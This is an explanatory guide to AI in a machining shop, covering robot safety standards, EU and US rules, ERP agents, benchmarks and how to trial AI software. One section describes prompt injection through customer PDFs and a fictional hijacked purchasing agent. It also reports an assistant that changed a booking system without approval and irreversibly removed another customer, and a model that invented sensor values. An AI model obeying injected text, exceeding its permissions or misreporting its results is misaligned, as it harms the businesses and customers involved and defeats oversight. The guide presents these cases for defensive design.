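Learned software can still add protection. The robot on the motor line worked without a fence, and a neural network monitored the area using laser measurements. The network slowed the robot to 70% of its normal speed when someone came near and stopped it when someone reached into the workspace. Kim and colleagues describe this monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system. A factory could use such a network to slow the robot early, avoiding many full stops, and rely on a certified scanner to stop it.

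### What the robot safety standard requires

The current safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218:2025. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) explains that Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for the companies that build robots into a workplace. The new edition includes the rules for robots that work next to people, which used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. According to ANSI, the US standards organisation, it also has two classes of robot with different safety requirements, a test for the maximum force of the weaker class, and cybersecurity rules.

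In a shared workspace, a robot must either keep a safe distance from people or be unable to hurt them on contact. To keep a safe distance, the robot uses sensors to slow down or stop as a person approaches. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot needs half a second to detect them and stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the sensors must cover at least that distance plus a margin. To prevent injury on contact, the integrator limits the robot's speed and force and measures the pressure a collision would exert.

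IDEC, a maker of automation equipment, points out that only a whole application, including the gripper, the workpieces and the task program, can be approved as collaborative, even though vendors advertise "collaborative robots". A slow robot arm may be harmless when carrying a foam block but dangerous when carrying a milled bracket with sharp burrs. By the same logic, a shop that retrains the AI model controlling a robot's movements should repeat the safety assessment, because the task has changed.

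### Accidents with industrial robots

The occupational safety institute NIOSH found 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots that struck a worker, often during maintenance. Learned control was rare in factories at the time, so these figures essentially cover conventionally programmed robots and can't show whether AI makes robots safer or more dangerous.

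The first risk to check is a robot restarting while a technician is in the cell to clear a jam. This can happen however well the robot's model recognises parts, so the technician should switch off the power and lock the switch before going in. Robots controlled by learned models could increase this risk, since every failed grip is another reason to enter the cell. A shop should record near misses as well as injuries, because deaths are too rare to reveal a problem in one factory.

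### The law in the European Union

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It puts safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning in its strictest category, which requires an independent body to take part in the assessment. The wording doesn't make clear whether this includes a model that stops learning before delivery, so a buyer should ask the manufacturer how it has classified the component.

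The regulation also sets rules for control systems that can change their own behaviour. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Data on safety-related decisions must be kept for a year. For all machines, nothing may prevent a stop once someone has given the command.

IBF Solutions reports that ISO 10218:2025 has been a harmonised standard under the old directive since 7 September 2026, so manufacturers that follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. Anyone buying a robot for delivery after 20 January should check that the standard is also listed under the new regulation.

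The AI Act would have added a second set of requirements for safety components that use machine learning, but in July 2026 the European Union moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few of its provisions apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A system that evaluates the workers at the machine can still fall under the AI Act's employment entry.

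The July law also narrowed the term "safety component". Software that only improves performance or checks product quality does not fulfil a safety function. But a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, so the makers of a feed controller can't exclude it just by calling it "optimisation". They have to show that a wrong feed rate can't cause a broken cutter to fly through the guard.

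### Lighter or stricter rules

Industry wanted the change so that manufacturers would not have to assess the same machine twice. *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, says that it saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. The association has an interest in the change, and many manufacturers would probably save less, because the AI Act already allowed them to build its checks into their existing procedures.

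Trade unions opposed the change. industriAll Europe, which represents industrial workers, argues that machinery has lost the strongest and most uniform safety requirements. Social Europe adds that failures can be fatal because AI is increasingly taking over functions from mechanical guards and people.

The effect of the move depends on requirements that the Commission has yet to write. According to a summary by the Northern Ireland Assembly, these must reflect the AI Act's main duties, including risk management, data quality and reporting serious incidents. If they do, workers lose little protection and manufacturers have only one procedure to follow. The AI Act's rules for such components would not have applied before August 2028 either, so the move creates a gap in protection only if the Commission is late or writes weaker rules.

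### The position in the United States

The United States has no equivalent to the EU's special category for learned safety components. The workplace safety agency OSHA has no rule specifically for robots and applies general rules, such as those on machine guards, locking the power during maintenance and the employer's duty to remove recognised hazards. ANSI R15.06, the national version of ISO 10218, is voluntary, but investigators can use it after an accident to judge whether a hazard was recognised. An American shop that installs a robot controlled by a learned model therefore carries more of the responsibility for deciding what is safe, and should ask the integrator for a written risk assessment that covers both the model and the robot arm.

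## Connecting the phases with AI agents

In most factories, people carry information from one phase to the next. An estimator types the quantity from an email into the ERP system, and a planner copies the due date from there into the scheduler. An AI agent with access to both systems can do this copying and use what it finds in one to choose the next step in the other.

### What an agent adds

Companies have connected their software with fixed interfaces for decades. If every accepted order has to go from the ERP system to the MES, a fixed interface transfers it cheaply and in the same way each time, and a language model would only add errors. An agent is useful when the steps depend on the request. To answer "Can we have another 100 brackets by Friday?", it has to check the stock level, the supplier's delivery time, the old quote and the schedule, but it may need none of these for the next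 email.

An agent that can only read the systems saves people from searching for information, and its mistakes are wrong answers on a screen. An agent with write access saves more work, but its mistakes do more damage because it can order material in the ERP system, push back another customer's job in the scheduler, and release work to the shop floor in the MES.

### A rush order from email to machine

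Suppose the email about the extra brackets arrives on Monday. The 100 brackets need 4.5 hours of milling and 3.5 hours of finishing. They cost the shop €1,100 and would sell for €1,210 at the usual 10% margin. The shop has 60 free blanks and has to buy 40 more. The agent works through tools, which are functions a programmer has made available to it, such as "look up stock" or "create purchase order".

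| Step | Tool called | Data changed | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the request | Document reader | New draft request in the ERP system | Estimator checks the critical fields |
| 2. Find the earlier job | ERP search | None | None |
| 3. Check the blanks | ERP stock | 60 blanks reserved for one day | None |
| 4. Test the date | Scheduler, on a copy of the schedule | None in the real schedule | None |
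| 5. Prepare the quote | ERP quotes | Draft quote for €1,210 | Estimator for the price, planner for the date |
| 6. Book the order | ERP sales | Confirmed sales order | Estimator compares the customer's acceptance with the quote |
| 7. Buy 40 blanks | ERP purchasing | Purchase order for €96 | None up to €200, buyer above that |
| 8. Move the jobs | Scheduler | Brackets go ahead of job 5 | Planner |
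| 9. Release the job | MES | Job appears at the milling machine | Planner, after the checks on the shop floor |

The steps that need no approval change nothing, expire by themselves or stay under a spending limit. In step 4, the scheduler finds that Friday is possible only if job 5, which belongs to another customer, ships a day late. The planner has to see this before the quote goes out, because once the customer has accepted, the shop will have to let one of the two customers down.

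The customer may also take a day to answer. By then the reservation has expired, and another job may have taken the free milling hours, so the agent should repeat steps 3 and 4 before it books the order.

### NVIDIA's blueprint

The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) describes a design for such systems, the Factory Operations Blueprint. A factory manager agent interprets each task and passes parts of it to specialist agents, while separate software enforces access rules. The company that installs the system connects its own data and tools and defines which decisions an operator must review. In NVIDIA's example, a camera on a circuit board line detects a possible defect. One agent inspects the board again, another sends a robot to take it to the repair station, and a third searches the machine data for the cause and writes a report.

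The design also covers rush orders. For Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, NVIDIA describes agents that run simulations to balance costs, existing orders, supplies and line setups, so that the planner doesn't have to query each system by hand. NVIDIA, the maker, says the complete system can save up to 20% of costs, but this is a possible saving, not a measured average.

The figures from the first users are no stronger. When NVIDIA announced the blueprint in June 2026, the electronics manufacturer Foxconn projected an 80% improvement in the time needed to find the cause of a fault, and its competitor Pegatron estimated a 15% cut in the cost of standby equipment. The blueprint can show a buyer how to arrange such a system, but the buyer should ask for results from a plant that has run one for several months. The whole system can run on a computer inside the factory, which makes it easier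 to comply with customers' confidentiality agreements.

### How agents perform in tests

Researchers have independently tested parts of this work. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) tested agents on 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used ERP system. In one of the easy tasks, four customers want 32 sound panels in total and the warehouse holds 27. Only one supplier sells as few as five panels in time, but its price would leave a margin of 14%, and a company rule requires 28.7%. The supplier that meets the rule has a minimum order of 11 panels, so the agent has to buy more than the customers need.

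Across all models and interfaces, the agents obeyed every rule in 25.9% of attempts and found the best possible plan in 17.4%. Plans that obeyed every rule were usually close to the best, so the agents' main weakness was breaking rules. In a real company, that means late deliveries or purchases below the supplier's minimum.

The way an agent reached the ERP system also made a large difference:

| Access to the ERP system | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Cost per task with GPT-5.5 |
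|---|---|---|---|
| Programming interface | 70.5% | 22.3% | $5.28 |
| Web pages, read as text | 46.5% | 7.7% | $17.65 |
| Screenshots and mouse clicks | 56.0% | 9.5% | $16.25 |

The last row covers only two models because the other two scored zero with screenshots. A task counted as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded. This overstates how well the agents would do in practice, since a shop places each order only once.

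The models date from spring 2026, and the averages include weaker models, so the best current agents probably do better. But a conventional solver needed only about six seconds on average to find the best plan for a hard task. Writing down the rules for the solver first took about 40 hours of interviews and reviews with ERP practitioners, plus the programming. This is worth the effort for a shop whose rules rarely change. The language model can then collect the facts, and the solver can make the plan.

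Agents can also fail when every tool works correctly. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with access to monitoring software for a welding process. The models were asked about small batches of welds, such as which of eight welds was the first made with a tool that was no longer new. Their accuracy ranged from 39% to 100%, and the three Claude models made no errors in the main test.

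The weakest model, GPT-4.1, often loaded all eight welds at once, although the software kept only the last one in memory. It then named the first weld on the list, and a technician would have had no reason to doubt that answer. On one question it gave the same wrong answer in all three runs, so asking again would not have exposed the error. When the researchers allowed only one tool call at a time, GPT-4.1 got all 60 answers right, up from 25. A company with an unreliable agent should therefore check its tools before it pays for a bigger model. A tool that requires the order number in every call is less likely to cause confusion than one that uses whichever order the agent opened last.

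Dividing the work among agents can help too. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes corrections for milling titanium blades. One agent calculates using only fixed tools, another looks up machining facts, and a critic rejects results that are implausible, outside safety limits or without a source, before a person decides. The system's success rate in using tools was up to 87.5 percentage points higher than that of a single model with the same tools, though this is again the best case.

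Missing information remains a problem for agents. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, 2025), an agent had to rearrange simulated blocks. It solved 80% of the basic tasks, but only 60% of those in which it could see just the top two blocks of each stack. Each figure is based on ten tasks, and the model dates from April 2025, so current agents should score higher. But factory records have similar gaps, for example when someone takes workpiece blanks from the shelf without recording it.

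### How a misread tolerance becomes a late order

Suppose an agent misreads ±0.05 mm as ±0.5 mm on the drawing for the original 200 brackets and stores the value in the ERP system. The pricing software leaves out a slow finishing cut and estimates 6 hours of milling instead of 9, so the quote is €1,870 instead of €2,200. The planning software leaves the same cut out of the routing, so the scheduler reserves 6 hours. At the machine, the machinist measures the first bracket against the drawing, finds it out of tolerance and adds the missing cut. The job takes 9 hours, so the next one starts 3 hours late and the brackets miss the truck.

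After the first misreading, every program calculated correctly from the number it received, so testing the pricing software or the scheduler separately would find no fault.

A simple calculation shows how quickly errors add up. Suppose an order goes through five handovers, each of them right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole order is right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

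so about 23 orders in 100 contain an error. If a check at each handover catches 80% of the errors and someone corrects them, the error rate per handover falls from 5% to 1%:

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

Shared data undermines this calculation, because the price, routing and schedule all depend on the same tolerance field. Five checks that used independent evidence and each caught 80% of errors would all miss a misread tolerance once in 3,125 times, but if all five compare their results with the ERP system, they miss it every time because they are comparing the wrong value with itself. Even the final inspection may accept the bad brackets if its limits come from the same field. A second agent that uses the same language model is also a weak check, because it may misread the drawing in the same way.

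At least one check therefore has to compare the values with the customer's drawing, ideally before the quote, when a correction takes a minute. The ERP system should also store where each value came from and which results depend on it. When someone corrects the tolerance, the software can then mark the price, routing and schedule for recalculation.

### Hostile documents and excessive permissions

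An agent that reads documents from outside the company may encounter text written to manipulate it. A language model receives its instructions and the documents as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in a customer's PDF as if it came from the shop. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Filters stop only some of these attacks, so the shop should also limit what a manipulated agent can do. For example, an agent that reads incoming drawings doesn't need the right to pay invoices or see other customers' prices.

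The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other partners, illustrates the danger with a fictional purchasing agent. To avoid delays, a company gives the agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and, with the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action runs under the trusted agent's name. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and checking those permissions at every action, not just when the agent starts.

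An agent can do harm without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites a news report from August about an AI assistant that reserved gym classes for its user. The assistant changed the booking system without approval to get around the limit on early reservations. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. An agent with the goal of delivering brackets by Friday could treat job 5 in the same way. The scheduler itself should therefore enforce the planner's approval in step 8, because an agent can ignore its instructions.

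The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken strictly, this advice would limit the agent in the example to searching and drafting. A €96 purchase under a fixed limit adds little risk, but releasing jobs to the machines without a planner adds a lot.

### The link to the machines

Operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment, needs extra protection because an intrusion can damage machines or injure people. Office computers constantly exchange messages with the outside world, so an agent with access to both the office and operational networks could give an attacker a path from an email attachment to a milling machine.

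*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, by CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partners, recommends sending selected data out of the plant network so that the AI system needs no permanent access to that network. In the bracket shop, the MES could copy machine status and finished quantities to an office database every minute, and the agent would read only the copy. To release a job, the agent would place a request in a queue, and the planner would confirm it at a terminal in the plant.

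The agencies also want a person involved when AI actively controls equipment. They write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, which is consistent with the case for separate safety functions on robots. Their advice is for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power plants, but a small shop can follow much of it with little effort. Before buying a machine with built-in AI, for example, the shop can ask whether the machine works without a constant internet connection and whether the operator can switch the AI off.

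### Limits, logs and a way back

The shop needs a weekly spending limit as well as a limit per order, because an agent stuck in a loop could place fifty orders of €96 and spend €4,800. It also needs a maximum number of schedule changes per day. An ordinary program has to enforce these limits, since an agent that makes a mistake may also miscount its own orders. The same program should compare the price on every purchase order with the supplier's offer. Rana and Ivanov built this check into their test because an agent can type any number into the price field.

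Approval matters most for irreversible actions, such as sending a quote or cutting metal. *AI Agents On the Machine Shop Floor* (Panchal, 2026), an article contributed by a software vendor, proposes leaving prices, customer commitments, production priorities and quality sign-offs to people. As with manual changes to the schedule, the approval screen should show the consequences, such as "Job 5 will be one day late".

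The log should contain every tool call with its inputs and the value it returned. Using such logs, Ajenifujah and colleagues traced each of the 15 failures in one of their audits to a particular mistake by the agent. The final answers alone would not have revealed, for example, that one model had invented sensor values, received seven error messages and answered anyway. The agent must not be able to edit the log, and its actions should appear under its own name, not that of the employee who started it.

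Rollback, or returning to an earlier state, works well for a database entry but not for a sent email. A shop can cancel a purchase order only if the supplier agrees. It therefore helps to list how each tool's effect can be reversed and by when. Each purchase and production order should also carry the number of the sales order it serves. If the customer cancels the rush order, the shop can then find the 40 blanks and reserved milling hours it no longer needs.

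The shop must also be able to work without the agent. Office staff may lose their skills, as the guidance on operational technology warns, just like planners who only approve finished plans. Once a quarter, the shop could switch the agent off for half a day and process its orders by hand. This would show whether staff can still find the supplier's phone number and the current schedule before an outage forces them to. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the agencies' advice to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment before efficiency. For a small shop, these benefits are worth half a day of slower work each quarter.

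### Who is liable for a shared failure

Suppose the customer sends a blurred drawing, the software supplier's agent misreads the tolerance, and the shop approves the quote and mills all 200 brackets without measuring the first one. The brackets don't fit, and the customer's assembly line stops. All three companies contributed to the loss.

The customer will usually hold the shop responsible, because the shop signed the contract for the parts. Blaming the software is unlikely to help much, as Air Canada found when it denied responsibility for its chatbot's answer. If the drawing was unreadable, the shop may be able to pass part of the loss back to the customer, depending on their contract and national law.

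Recovering money from the software supplier can be harder, because software contracts often cap the supplier's liability. Suppose the batch cost €2,000 and the customer claims €5,000 for the stopped line. If the cap is one year's fee of €1,200, the shop could be left with €5,800 of the €7,000 loss. Before signing the contract, the shop should compare the cap with the largest order the agent may handle.

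When a shop uses agents from several suppliers, it may be unclear whose software failed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a case in which several agents approve a payment together and scattered logs make it hard to tell which one caused the error. They recommend settling legal accountability in advance. The shop and its suppliers would therefore need to agree in writing who keeps which logs, who pays for a misreading, and whether a supplier may replace the underlying model without notice.

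The shop can also prevent many of these disputes by listing the values that determine the price, such as "tightest tolerance ±0.5 mm", in the order confirmation and asking the customer to check them. The customer may then notice the missing zero before anyone cuts metal. If the customer confirms the wrong value, the shop at least has a record of what both sides agreed.

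## Choosing where to start and judging the result

Before a shop lets agents run orders through all its systems, it needs one use of AI with a proven financial return. Other manufacturers' experience is only a limited guide to choosing that use, because survey results differ even on how many manufacturers use AI.

### How many manufacturers use AI

In 2025, 20.0% of companies in the European Union used AI, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, which is based on Eurostat data. The share was above 60% in information and communication and generally below 12% in construction. Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026*, a summary of the same statistics, places manufacturing in the middle. The figures cover companies with at least ten employees and count any use of AI, however small.

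The United States has better data on factories, from a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* and found that 22.8% used some form of AI in 2021. Language models were not yet widely available then, so today's share is almost certainly higher.

In Germany, 37% of companies with at least ten employees use AI, up from 26% a year earlier, according to the national statistical office (Destatis, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). The digital industry's association puts the share of companies using AI at 57% (Bitkom, *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI*, 2026). Engels and Scheufen found almost 61% in industry and related services (*KI in Unternehmen*, 2026), while Zimmermann found 20% among small and medium-sized companies (*Künstliche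 Intelligenz im Mittelstand*, 2026).

Older surveys are even further apart. Abdelaal cites a 2023 survey by the research institute ZEW, in which 10% of German manufacturers had introduced AI, and a 2021 poll for Google Cloud, in which 79% used it daily. Growth in adoption can't explain the gap, because the higher figure is from the earlier survey.

Differences between the samples can explain part of the gap. Retail-News' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen in Deutschland nutzt inzwischen KI* (2026) reports that 73% of large companies in the Destatis survey used AI, but only 33% of small ones. A poll that mostly reaches large companies will therefore get a much higher figure than one like Zimmermann's, which includes companies with fewer than five employees.

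The definition of AI matters just as much. In the American survey, 23% of plants used AI when the researchers counted both technologies, such as image recognition, and tasks, such as quality control. With the narrower list from an earlier survey, the share in the same data fell to 13%. The survey separately recorded that nearly 65% of plants used predictive analytics, meaning statistical models that forecast from past data. If those models had counted as AI, the share would have been at least that high.

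A high adoption figure can also include companies that use AI very little. Half of the AI users in the survey by Engels and Scheufen relied entirely on free tools, so a company where one employee drafts emails with a free chatbot can count as an AI user just like a company with a learned scheduler.

None of these surveys divides AI use by the four phases. Inzonex's *How EU manufacturers use AI* reports that 27.1% of the EU manufacturers with AI used it for marketing and sales in 2024, and 26.2% for production processes. Zimmermann found that 14% of smaller German companies in all industries generated text with AI and 10% used text recognition, but only 3% used it for data analysis and 1% to move machines, so most of this use is probably in the office. The American survey covered six tasks, including scheduling, maintenance and sales forecasting, but not reading drawings, pricing or writing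 NC programs.

### Losses before gains

The largest study of what AI does to factories found that productivity fell at first. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined the 2021 plant survey with data on about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 and 2017. They gave each plant a score for how many AI technologies and uses it reported, and measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs, including labour, materials and machines. The table shows how productivity differed when AI use was one standard deviation higher:

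| Comparison | Difference in productivity |
|---|---|
| Plants with similar size, equipment and management in 2021 | −1.33% |
| Plants that used more AI because they had the expertise, 2021 | −44% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About −2% |

The first comparison may miss differences between plants that the survey did not record. For the second, the researchers needed something that raised AI use but had no other effect on output, so they used plant managers' answers about barriers to AI. Plants whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier used more AI, and the researchers assumed that AI expertise affected productivity only through AI use.

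The 44% loss applies only to plants whose AI use depended on having this expertise, about 3% of the sample. These plants were less digitised than average, which may have increased their losses. In job shops, expertise did not lead to more AI use. McElheran and colleagues expected this, because products that change with every order give image recognition too few repeated examples to learn from. The 44% figure therefore can't be used to predict the bracket shop's results.

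Firms that used AI in 2017 then grew faster in employment, sales and output per worker until 2021. Economists call this pattern of a dip followed by growth a J-curve. But the comparison includes only firms that survived until 2021, so it leaves out any that adopted AI and failed.

The study also suggests where the losses came from. Plants with more AI had more half-finished goods waiting between operations. Plants at least 25 years old also dropped proven management habits, such as going through performance figures with the workers, which explained roughly half of their loss. A shop that installs a dashboard should therefore keep discussing the figures with its workers, for example at a morning whiteboard meeting.

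The evidence has several weaknesses. The 1.33% difference became statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for the value of each plant's equipment. The assumption behind the 44% can't be proved, because a manager who is confident about AI may also run the plant differently in other ways. Results from job shops and single-plant firms do support the assumption, because expertise there did not increase AI use and had no clear link to productivity. In the abstract of an earlier version, also called *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), the researchers reported "causal evidence", but in the later version they write that they are not aiming for definitive causal estimates. They also don't know when each plant introduced AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasts.

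### Six questions for choosing a first use

In the American survey, 43% of plant managers named cost as a barrier to AI, and 28% had difficulty finding a use for it. A shop can compare possible uses with six questions:

1. How often does the decision come up?
2. What does an error cost?
3. How long does it take until someone notices?
4. Can the shop still undo it then?
5. Does the shop have the data?
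6. Who checks the result, and against what?

How often a task comes up affects both the savings and how soon a company can judge the software. If the task comes up 36 times a week, the company can tell within a month whether the software works, but if it comes up twice a week, that may take a year.

The bracket shop finishes 12 jobs a week. If it wins a third of its quotes, it has to price about 36 requests a week. The table compares one possible use from each phase, with rough figures that a real shop would replace with its own:

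| | Order intake: read requests and drawings | Work preparation: draft NC programs | Detailed planning: sequence the jobs | Production: inspect parts by camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per week | 36 | 8 new programs | 5 daily plans | Up to 2,400 parts |
| Cost of an error | €200 of work missing from the price | €10 for a spoiled part, thousands for a collision | €300 for a late order | €10 to €200 per missed defect |
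| Time until noticed | Minutes if someone checks, otherwise weeks | Hours, at the dry run or first part | Days | Weeks, when the customer complains |
| Can be undone | Until the quote goes out | Until the first cut | Until the machine starts | Until delivery |
| Data | Drawings and old quotes | Design files and tool list | Routings, often with wrong times | Few pictures of each new part |
| Who checks | Estimator, against the drawing | Planner and machinist | Planner | Inspector for flagged parts, nobody for the rest |

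The last two rows can rule out a use, however much it might save. Camera inspection fails on both in this shop, although it could come first for a manufacturer that makes the same bracket all year. Scheduling has to wait until the routings contain measured times. The OECD's chapter *AI in manufacturing* lists similar obstacles from the literature, including old IT systems in scheduling and the need for many labelled pictures in inspection.

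Of the two remaining options, reading requests is a better start than drafting NC programs. A drafted program may save more time per case, but its worst error is far more expensive, and the shop would learn slowly from only eight new programs a week.

Suppose an estimator needs 12 minutes to read a request by hand and 5 minutes with the software, including the check of the critical fields. At €60 an hour, the 7 minutes saved are worth €7 per request, or €252 a week. If an undetected misreading costs €200, the software breaks even when

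€7 ÷ €200 = 3.5%

of the requests contain an additional error of this kind. The calculation counts every such error in full, even though the shop loses money only on quotes it wins, because a quote that is too low is especially likely to win. The price of the software comes on top. At €100 a week, or about €2.80 per request, the limit falls to 2.1%.

### Running the software silently

For the first four weeks, the estimators work as usual and record how long each request takes as a baseline. The software reads the same requests, but the estimators don't see its results, because people tend to accept a figure they have seen.

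A colleague then rereads the critical fields on all the drawings without knowing which reading came from whom. At two minutes each, 144 requests take about five hours. The result might look like this:

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator right | 115 | 18 |
| Estimator wrong | 7 | 4 |

The software made an error on 22 requests and the estimator on 11. Both read the same drawings, so neither had an easier set. The difference in accuracy comes from the 25 requests that only one of them got right, 18 for the estimator and 7 for the software. If they were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 23 trials.

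On its own, the software is clearly worse than the estimator, but it was right on 7 of the 11 requests that the estimator misread. The shop could therefore also use it to check the estimator's readings and flag disagreements. This would save no time but would prevent some expensive quoting errors.

### Testing it in daily work

The silent run can't show how much time the software saves, because nobody is checking its output yet. In the second stage, the estimators use the software for even-numbered requests and process odd-numbered ones by hand. The numbers have to follow the order of arrival so that nobody can choose which requests the software gets.

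The recorded time has to include checking, corrections and questions to colleagues. If the times typically vary by 6 minutes, 90 requests in each group over five weeks are enough to estimate the average saving to within about 2 minutes.

Serious errors are harder to measure because they are rare. The colleague rereads the quotes made with the software before they go out and counts the errors the estimator missed. The trial needs 85 requests without a serious error to establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3.5%, or 134 requests if one serious error occurs. With the stricter limit of 2.1%, even an error-free trial would need 142 requests, which would take almost eight weeks.

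Some errors appear only on the shop floor, so the shop should mark every order from the trial and record any extra planning or milling hours caused by a misreading. Because the average lead time is five weeks, the count will not be complete until weeks after the last quote. Without it, the shop cannot tell whether extra work for the machinists has offset the time the estimators saved.

### Deciding when to stop

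The shop should write down two rules before the trial begins. The first protects customers and applies at any time. For example, the shop switches off the software if it sends a quote without approval, shows one customer's data to another, or causes two serious errors that reach customers.

The shop applies the second rule only on a fixed date, to decide whether the software is worth keeping. For example, the shop keeps it if it saves at least 4 minutes per request over the five weeks and the error rate is below the limit. Because of the J-curve, the estimators should practise for two weeks before the measurements start, or the trial may mostly measure their first attempts.

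A manager who checks the results every week and ends the trial as soon as they look good is more likely to be misled. Useless software has a 5% chance of appearing to make a significant difference in a single test at the end, but about a 14% chance if the manager runs five equally spaced tests and can stop after any of them.

### Retesting after changes

The result applies to the software and the requests in the trial. The supplier may replace the underlying model, or a new customer may send drawings in a different style. The shop should therefore keep 50 of the reread requests, including the difficult ones, as a permanent test and rerun them after every update and at least twice a year.

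An update can make quoting riskier without changing the total score. For example, the new version might correctly read five requests that the old one misread, but make errors about general tolerances in five others. The supplier should not receive the correct answers, since it could then tune the software to the test.

### How trials mislead

Trials most often flatter the software when people choose what it gets. Suppose it actually slows the estimators down, from 8 minutes to 9 for clean drawings and from 20 to 22 for scans. If they give it mostly clean drawings and keep the scans for themselves, the averages look like this:

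| | Share of clean drawings | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| With the software | 90% | 10.3 minutes |
| By hand | 30% | 16.4 minutes |

The software appears to save 6 minutes per request, although it is slower on both types of drawing. Splitting the results by type of drawing shows the error, and assigning the requests by number prevents it.

Timing can have a similar effect because a shop usually looks for help after a bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway. Alibaba's restocking pilot started with badly managed products and likewise showed a much larger benefit than the later rollout. Comparing results with the group that works by hand during the same weeks protects against this, because a quiet month helps both groups.

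During a trial, the supplier's staff may also correct errors, clean up data or answer questions within minutes. The shop should record their hours and ask how much of this work the normal contract includes. The estimators are also more careful while someone is measuring them, so the shop should time the checks again six months later and slip in a few requests with known errors.

Finally, a trial can measure a real improvement that is worth almost nothing to the business. In the best schedule for the five jobs, milling takes 28 hours and the whole set takes 30. If AI halved every finishing time, it would save 13.5 hours of finishing work, but the set would still take 29 hours because milling is the bottleneck. Likewise, if the milling machines are already full, faster quotes bring in more orders, but the shop can't finish work any faster, so the backlog grows.

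The shop also gains the €252 a week only if the estimators use the 4.2 hours for useful work. They could answer requests that the shop now turns away, or compare the estimated and actual hours of finished jobs. The manager should therefore decide before the trial what the free time is for, and later check whether that work was done.
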